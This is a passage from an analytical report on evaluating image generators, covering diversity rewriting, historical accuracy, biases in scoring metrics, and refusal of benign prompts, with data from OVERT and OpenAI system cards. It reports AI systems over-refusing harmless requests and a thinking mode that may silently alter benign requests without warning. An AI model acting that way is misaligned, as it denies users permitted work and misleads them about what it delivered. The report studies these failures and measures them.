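Prompt rewriting scored highest on precision, recall and F1. This is good evidence that a context-aware rewriter can add diversity without overriding the prompt, but the test was fairly easy. Each prompt names a well-known kind of person, and Llama 3 probably learned the answers from sources similar to those the researchers checked. Prompts where only the setting implies who was there would be harder. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, "Olympic medal winner" is among the prompts with an assigned race.

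Under DivBench, every group should appear when a prompt doesn't specify one, but it sets no proportions. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a prompt rewriter that lets the user choose the proportions, such as equal shares or real-world statistics. One of its example targets for "doctor" is 55.2 percent White, 19.7 percent Asian and 5.8 percent Black, with other groups making up the rest.

### Historical scenes

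Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the historical errors on a larger scale in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of 756 groups of participants in real events, with and without an instruction to show diverse groups. The FairFace classifier then assigned each face to one of seven racial categories. Accuracy is the share of the seven categories that the picture correctly includes or leaves out.

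| Prompt for DALL·E 3 | Accuracy | Racial groups too many, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Event and participants only | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With the diversity instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| With the instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| With the instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The diversity instruction made the pictures less accurate, and adding historical facts from Wikipedia more than reversed the loss. The comparison favours this method, however, because Wan and colleagues used the same kind of Wikipedia search to decide the right answers. The pictures were also inaccurate without the instruction, perhaps partly because DALL·E 3's own rewriter was already adding diversity. FairFace may also have mislabelled some faces, and in a picture of a crowd each mistake can add a demographic group that isn't there.

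### A well-drawn picture of the wrong person

Neither DivBench nor Wan and colleagues' study reports FID, CLIPScore, aesthetic scores or preference scores. But we can work out from the definitions how a sharp, attractive picture of a woman in papal robes, made for the prompt "a pope in St Peter's Square", would affect each metric.

FID and the aesthetic predictor would almost certainly miss the error, since neither uses the prompt. COCO's captions describe everyday scenes, so few evaluators using them would generate a pope at all.

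CLIPScore does use the prompt, but the picture contains both the robes and the square. The score might fall slightly if CLIP associates popes with men, and it would probably recover if the evaluator used a rewritten prompt that specifies a woman. A question-answering test such as TIFA would check whether the picture shows a pope, not whether the pope is a man.

Even if a score fell after a prompt was rewritten, that would be weak evidence of a quality cost, because the score might also fall for a harmless change such as showing a female plumber. *Bias at the End of the Score* compared scores for pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. For prompts that named an occupation, the scores tended to follow American employment statistics, with men scoring higher in mostly male jobs and women in mostly female ones. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number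 of mostly female jobs, while women did not score higher in mostly male ones. HPS and ImageReward generally gave White people the highest scores, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". They would therefore probably give higher scores to historically accurate founding fathers, but they might also give lower scores after a harmless change to the medic's race or gender.

In the same study, researchers adjusted the starting noise of images to raise their scores, using prompts that didn't mention race. After they maximised HPS, 89.2 percent of the images that had shown non-White people showed people classified as White. The figure was 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP. A developer who selects or tunes images with these scores could undo the effect of a diversity measure without noticing.

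Skin tone alone seems to affect the aesthetic predictor's scores much less. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. The predictor tended to score the unaltered photograph highest, and favoured lighter skin by only 0.032 points. On AI-generated faces it had favoured darker skin by 0.211 points, so tests on generated faces can be misleading. These results are consistent with the other audit, because perceived race also depends on features such as hair and face shape.

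### Scores before and after a change in who appears

Onoda and colleagues provide the most direct measurements. They tested four versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, among others, on 200 occupation prompts with 16 images each. MultiMaxPO, their own method, fine-tunes the model with reinforcement learning and rewards sets of images that cover different groups. To measure the balance among $D$ groups with shares $p_d$, they used

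$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_d |p_d - 1/D|}{2\,(1 - 1/D)}$$

which is 1 when all shares are equal and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. With five groups, a mix of 60 percent from one group and 10 percent from each of the others gives $F = 1 - 0.8/1.6 = 0.5$, about the same as the untuned model.

| Version | Balance of five racial groups ($F$) | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
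| Untuned | 0.494 | 0.784 | 5.42 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | 0.516 | 0.731 | 5.42 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.733 | 5.51 | 0.156 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.793 | 5.56 | 0.225 |

MultiMaxPO greatly changed the demographic balance of the people in the images, but the other scores barely moved. FairImagen hardly changed the balance, yet CLIP similarity fell by almost a third. The scores therefore don't track the demographics of the people shown. The fall more likely reflects another change to the images, perhaps a real loss of prompt adherence, which did not register in the aesthetic score at all. Onoda and colleagues chose the settings that gave FairImagen and Weak Guidance their best balance, which may have worsened their other scores.

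None of these methods rewrites the prompt, but the scores depend only on the images and prompts, so they would work the same way for a rewriter. A bigger limitation is that jobs such as underwriter don't imply a particular race, so no version could make an error like Gemini's. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that their target of equal shares doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. *FairImagen* (2025) did include prompts with a historically fixed gender, and found that most of the models it tested still drew mainly men.

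Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to rewriting in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*. Many recent generators use a language model to interpret the prompt, following hidden instructions from the developer. They found that these generators followed prompts better than older designs but showed a narrower range of people, so an evaluator who measured only prompt adherence would have recorded an improvement. For example, a prompt for a female civil engineer often gave a White woman with blonde hair.

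The proposed remedy, FairPro, has the language model write new instructions for each prompt that keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. GenEval scores hardly changed, from 0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image and from 0.785 to 0.784 for SANA 1.5. GenEval wouldn't detect a change in who appears, but comparing images made from the same prompt did. For prompts that named only an occupation, the average CLIP similarity between these images fell from 0.871 to 0.744 for SANA 1.5 and from 0.895 to 0.856 for Qwen-Image.

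### Asking people how varied the images are

Measures of variety also need checking against human judgement. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, first had to find a question that people could answer reliably for *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025). They made sets of images for which they knew the right answer. For example, one set showed the same kind of flower in eight colours and another showed eight kinds of red flower, so the first should be judged more varied in colour.

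| What raters had to do | Correct with 4 images per set | Correct with 8 images per set |
|---|---|---|
| Say which set is more diverse | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Say which set is more diverse in a named attribute, such as colour | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Count the values of that attribute in each set, then compare | – | 77.9% |

Raters did no better than chance when the question didn't name an attribute. To test whether Safe Latent Diffusion reduces variety, one would therefore probably need to ask raters about something specific, such as which of two sets of dogs has more varied expressions.

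The team then used the counting version to compare five generators on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and colour. Raters agreed closely with one another and found Imagen 3 significantly more varied than Imagen 2.5, but the two had the same average on Gecko, a measure of prompt adherence (0.9591 out of 1). Muse 2.2 had the same average too, which is strange, so the figures may contain an error.

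With these ratings, Albuquerque and colleagues could test automatic measures of variety. They used the Vendi score, the rough count of distinct images that Shekhawat and colleagues also reported. If $K$ is the table of cosine similarities between the feature vectors of $n$ images and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

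Eight identical images give one eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1. Eight completely unrelated images give eight eigenvalues of 1/8 and a score of 8. Two unrelated groups of four identical images score 2.

The score depends on which network supplies the features, so the researchers tried several, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. Excluding ties, the scores matched the raters' choice about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and no network was significantly better than the others. When the raters' counts differed by more than four, agreement rose to about 80 percent, and networks that used only the image, such as Inception and DINOv2, did best. None of the networks worked well for detecting when two sets were equally varied.

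Inception's good result suggests that FID misses repetition within a prompt mainly because evaluators generate one image per caption, rather than because of Inception's features. But Inception did poorly on the sets with known answers, where one thing varied while another stayed the same. The researchers expect it to struggle when, for example, the background changes but the animal doesn't. Eight pictures of the same man in eight offices could therefore get a high Vendi score with Inception features.

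Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general vision-language model instructed to count only the values of the named attribute, was more accurate than the human raters on the sets with known answers. Albuquerque and colleagues excluded people from their main prompts, but they suggest that their method could measure demographic diversity without a classifier that sorts faces into categories. The method would still need something like DivBench's list of fixed attributes, because a rater who correctly counted the ethnic groups among Gemini's German soldiers would rate those pictures as highly diverse.

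## Blocked requests and refusals of benign prompts

Besides drawing the wrong people, Gemini refused harmless prompts. When a model refuses one, the user gets no image, and there is nothing for the standard metrics and preference models to score. Such refusals can even raise the average score of the remaining images, as in the earlier example of refused medical prompts.

### How refusals change an average

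Suppose that the images for all the prompts would average $m$, and that a filter refuses a share $r$ of the prompts, whose images would have averaged $m_r$. The average then rises by

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,(m - m_r)$$

If 1,000 benign prompts average a raw CLIPScore of 0.300 and the filter refuses 50 whose images would have averaged 0.260, the average of the other 950 rises by 0.05/0.95 × 0.040, or about 0.002, to 0.302. The score rises when the filter refuses prompts that the model draws poorly and falls when it refuses prompts that the model draws well. Refusals probably raise the score more often than they lower it. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model had a CLIPScore of 0.261 on COCO captions and 0.250 on their safety prompts, though most of those prompts asked for unsafe images.

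An evaluator can remove the false gain by comparing the two systems only on the 950 prompts that both answered. Both then score 0.302, which is correct but doesn't reflect the 50 missing images. Counting each refusal as zero lowers the average to 0.287. That works for CLIPScore, but it can raise the average on a preference model, whose scores have no natural zero. Friedrich and colleagues' models averaged about −1.2 on ImageReward. If a filter refused a random 5 percent of the prompts and each refusal counted as zero, the average would rise to −1.14. That gain is larger than the 0.035 difference they found between the filtered and unfiltered models.

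Some systems return a black picture instead of an error message, and that picture can be scored. Suppose a black picture has a raw cosine of 0.18 with a typical prompt. If the evaluator keeps the 50 black pictures in the sample, the average CLIPScore falls to 0.296. FID should also get worse. In the clutter example, if a model matches the reference exactly, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and 5 percent of its images are replaced with black pictures that have zero clutter, the mean falls to 9.5, the standard deviation rises to about 4.47, and FID rises from 0 to 0.47. If the evaluator deletes the black pictures as failed generations, both effects disappear.

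Partial refusals are easier to miss. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes requesting six images at once through the company's API. Sometimes the request fails with an error, and sometimes it returns fewer images with no explanation. If an output filter rejects 30 percent of a prompt's images at random, it blocks all six only 0.07 percent of the time. An evaluator who records a refusal only when no images are returned would report almost no refusals and average the scores of the images that got through.

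### OVERT

To find out how often image generators refuse benign prompts, researchers need prompts that sound risky but aren't. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,600 of them in nine categories, including violence, privacy and copyright.

The WildGuardMix dataset includes harmless questions that chatbots are likely to refuse. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash converted these questions into image prompts and then wrote variations. For example, "What is James Bond's driving license number?" became a request for a picture of James Bond's DMV record. The questions about violence and discrimination were too mild to make image generators refuse, so Gemini wrote the prompts for those two categories directly.

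Gemini also judged whether each prompt was harmless, and removed some of its own conversions. For example, it had turned a harmless question about forgery into a request to show someone forging a signature on a cheque. Because a model may be too lenient with its own work, people checked 100 prompts in each category, and in every category they agreed with more than 92 percent of Gemini's "benign" labels.

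Finally, the researchers gave each prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model that accepts and produces both text and images, and kept only the prompts it refused often enough. Because OVERT's prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, its refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

The team tested five systems on 200 prompts per category. DALL·E 3 appears twice, through OpenAI's API and through ChatGPT, where they tested only 100 prompts per category, by hand. They counted error messages, written refusals and black images as refusals. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, which doesn't refuse prompts by itself, they counted the images that a separate safety checker flagged.

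| Benign prompts that sound like | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 (API) | DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of personal privacy | 36.0% | 7.5% | 88.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Copyright violations | 9.5% | 5.5% | 47.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Sexual content | 68.0% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
| Illegal activities | 48.0% | 42.5% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 1.5% |
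| Violence | 32.5% | 15.0% | 34.0% | 86.5% | 1.5% |
| Average of all nine categories | 29.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% | 35.9% | 2.0% |

FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5 percent of the benign prompts that sound violent, so it would probably have refused the one for the boxer with the bleeding eyebrow. Cheng and colleagues had set its safety tolerance to the lowest level, and it might refuse fewer prompts at other settings.

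DALL·E 3 refused almost three times as many benign prompts in ChatGPT as through the API. The researchers suspect that both had the same safety mechanisms but ChatGPT applied stricter policies. If so, FID and CLIPScore on COCO captions could be nearly the same for both, because the same model generates the images. The developer in the forum post reports the opposite problem with gpt-image-2, a later OpenAI model, saying that the API blocked prompts that ChatGPT always accepted.

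Not every refusal in the table is a mistake. Three vision-language models judged the images that the systems produced, and by majority vote found 10.8 percent of Stable Diffusion's images harmful, even though the prompts were benign. An ideal output filter would have blocked those images. The user would still have lost a legitimate picture, but the generator would be at fault, not the filter. The harmful share was highest for copyright (22 percent), where people disagree most about what should count as harmless. OVERT treats educational use of copyrighted material as acceptable, but some companies may not.

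### Refusing harmful and benign prompts

Cheng and colleagues also used Gemini to rewrite the benign test prompts into harmful ones, producing 1,785 prompts that a system should refuse. They counted a response as safe if the system refused or if the three judges found the image harmless.

| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
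| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 (API) | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety, and describes the result as a fundamental trade-off. That value apparently comes from plotting each system once for each of four broad category groups. Using only the five system averages in the table, the correlation is 0.7, and without Stable Diffusion, which hardly refuses anything, it is 0.4.

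DALL·E 3 through the API is the main exception to the trade-off. It refused fewer benign prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model and can take context into account. Among filters of the same quality, stricter ones refuse more benign and harmful prompts, as the two versions of DALL·E 3 illustrate, but a better filter can refuse fewer benign prompts and still catch more harmful ones.

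Some of the filters were poor at telling benign prompts from harmful ones. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 percent of the benign prompts and 58.4 percent of the harmful ones. With about 200 prompts of each kind, that difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT also refused more of the benign prompts (74 against 67 percent), but with 100 prompts of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. In one pair, a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while a prompt for a realistic scene of smugglers marking routes on a map was accepted.

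The systems in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, so newer generators may behave differently.

### Fewer refusals, different pictures

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether rewriting benign prompts could prevent refusals. Gemini rephrased the prompts that sound sexual or illegal, either by adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, or by replacing the sensitive words. People judged that the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning in 66.2 percent of cases for those that sound sexual and 44.0 percent for those that sound illegal.

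Refusal rates fell after rewriting for every system tested. But a user benefits only if the system returns an image that still shows what they requested. Multiplying the share of prompts accepted after rewriting by the share that kept their meaning gives a rough estimate of the share of users who would benefit.

| Prompts | System | Accepted before | Accepted after rewriting | Accepted with meaning kept (estimate) |
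|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound sexual | Imagen 3 | 32.0% | 49.5% | 33% |
| | DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | 63.5% | 93.0% | 62% |
| | FLUX1.1 Pro | 38.0% | 58.1% | 38% |
| Sound illegal | Imagen 3 | 52.0% | 98.0% | 43% |
| | DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT) | 26.0% | 97.0% | 43% |
| | FLUX1.1 Pro | 27.5% | 54.0% | 24% |

Rewriting clearly improves results only for DALL·E 3 on the illegal-sounding prompts. For Imagen 3 on the same prompts, it nearly eliminated refusals but would leave fewer users with the picture they wanted. The estimate assumes that systems accept faithful and unfaithful rewrites equally often. Rewrites that drop the sensitive part probably pass more easily, which would make the figures in the last column too high.

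A refusal rate can thus improve while users get no more of what they asked for. This matters more as commercial systems alter requests instead of blocking them. According to *A Safety Report*, Google's Nano Banana Pro changes prompts to produce safer images, whereas ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through. Under Cheng and colleagues' definition of a refusal, an image made from an altered prompt counts as a success.

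### OpenAI's figures from 2025

Most users can't tell how often a commercial system refuses benign requests, so they depend on what the developer publishes. OpenAI published such figures when it launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by the head of the company's model behaviour team, describes the launch as part of a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

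OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports two measures. "Not_unsafe" is the share of cases in which the system produces nothing that violates policy, and "not_overrefuse" is the share in which it does not wrongly refuse a request that complies with policy. OpenAI tested the system on thousands of conversations from outside testers, automatically generated conversations, and written prompts modelled on real-world use. It compared a configuration that only filtered the prompt and the finished image with one that also let the chat model decline to start the image generator. The table converts the measures into error rates.

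| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat model | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the chat model prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe outputs but more than doubled wrongful refusals. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful the prevented images were, but reporting both results at least lets readers see it. FID and CLIPScore on COCO captions would probably have been the same for both configurations.

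The rate of wrongful refusals varies by a factor of about 20 depending on the prompts, from 14.4 to 0.7 percent. At the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports, even the lower rate would mean about 28 million wrongful refusals a week. The true number could be much lower, because the real-world prompts came from sensitive categories and the company has since replaced the system.

"Not_overrefuse" also depends on the company's own policy, so a stricter policy doesn't necessarily worsen the figure. At launch, OpenAI refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. An illustrator who asked for a harmless landscape in such a style would not get the image, but the refusal would not count as a mistake because the policy prohibited the request.

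OpenAI did not allow users to edit photorealistic pictures of children, and it used a classifier to recognise them. The classifier correctly labelled 77.6 percent of 919 photorealistic pictures of adults. OpenAI had tuned it to label unclear cases as children, so some adults would have been unable to edit photographs of themselves. Scores that compare finished images with prompts would not reflect these blocked edits.

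### Adversarial prompts only

OpenAI continued to publish the measure for a while. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on a video generator, reports "not_overrefuse" scores for six categories, ranging from 94.6 percent for self-harm to 99.1 percent for extremism and hate, with 97.0 percent for violence and gore.

OpenAI's cards for its 2026 image systems give less information about benign requests. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports results only on prompts designed to produce violations. Its main measure, "safe output", is the share of images that broke no policy or were caught by the filters. Images 2.0 scored 99.1 percent, but a system that blocked every request would score 100 percent, so the measure cannot detect over-refusal.

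Of the 3,112 images that Images 2.0 generated in the same test, the automated grader classified 685 as policy violations and the other 2,427 as acceptable. OpenAI reports how many of the 685 the filters caught (658), but not how many of the 2,427 they would have blocked by mistake. That number would give some indication of how often the filters block benign requests, but it would come from adversarial prompts, so it would not replace a test on benign ones.

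In its test of Images 2.5, OpenAI treats a higher value as better for both safe images and blocked requests. The larger model blocked 89.1 percent of prompts about sexual content and produced a safe image for 10.4 percent. For political prompts, the figures were 9.2 and 90.4 percent, respectively. OpenAI counts any adversarial prompt that ended without an image as "blocked", so the category would include a harmless picture that a filter stopped by mistake.

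The company also has a monitor that blocks images with dangerous biological information. It says the monitor's precision, the share of blocked images that should have been blocked, is comparable to that of its text-based safeguards, but gives no figure. That figure would matter to people with benign requests, such as a biology teacher who wants a diagram of a virus.

OpenAI's current system is Images 2.6. The company's *Deployment safety* page lists the system card for Images 2.6 and says that it covers safety evaluations, but does not specify whether they include benign prompts.

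### Thinking mode

The thinking mode of Images 2.0 develops the user's prompt before generating the image, as prompt revision does in DALL·E 3. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe images and compared it with the standard mode on the same adversarial prompts, running them repeatedly in thinking mode to collect enough violations.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
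| Images that violate policy, before the filters | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the filters catch | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images that get past the filters, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two modes are almost equally safe after filtering. The filters catch a smaller share of violations in thinking mode, perhaps because the violations that remain are subtler, but thinking mode produces far fewer of them. The modes differ mainly in what the user receives. The filters stop a violating image in about 21 percent of generations in standard mode, compared with about 6 percent in thinking mode. For most of the other 15 percent, thinking mode presumably produces a safe picture related to the request.

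For a harmful request this is probably an improvement on a refusal. The risk is that the model does the same for benign requests. It might draw the boxer with a clean eyebrow and give the user a polished picture with no warning of the change. Neither a refusal count nor the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, would detect this. HPSv3 might even score the cleaner picture higher, given its bias towards cheerful and tidy images.

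An evaluator could test for blocked and refused requests with benign prompts that include a sensitive detail, on subjects such as surgery, contact sports or war photography. The filters would run as they do for users. The score would be the share of requests that produce an image showing the sensitive detail, so refusals and images that omit it would both count as failures. A vision model could check each image by answering a question such as "Is the eyebrow bleeding?", with people checking a sample of its answers because vision models tend to answer "yes".

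Comparing the two modes directly would not be enough, because thinking mode also improves images for reasons unrelated to safety. A set of neutral prompts, with details such as colours and counts, can help to separate the two effects. Suppose the modes gave these results:

| Prompts | Standard mode | Thinking mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral details | 88% | 93% | +5 |
| Sensitive details | 81% | 78% | −3 |

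If thinking helps equally with both kinds of prompt when safety plays no part, then the safety training lowered the score on the sensitive details by 8 points. The standard mode's 81 percent might come from delivering 90 percent of the images and getting the detail right in 90 percent of those. Thinking mode's 78 percent might come from delivering 98 percent and getting the detail right in 80 percent of those. Thinking mode would then look 8 points better if only refusals were counted.

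The assumption that reasoning helps equally across prompts is doubtful, since it may help more with counting spectators than with drawing a wound. OpenAI could avoid this assumption by running the same prompts through versions of the thinking model from before and after the safety training. Outsiders can only compare the modes OpenAI offers, and they would need to collect several images per prompt and record every request that returned no image.
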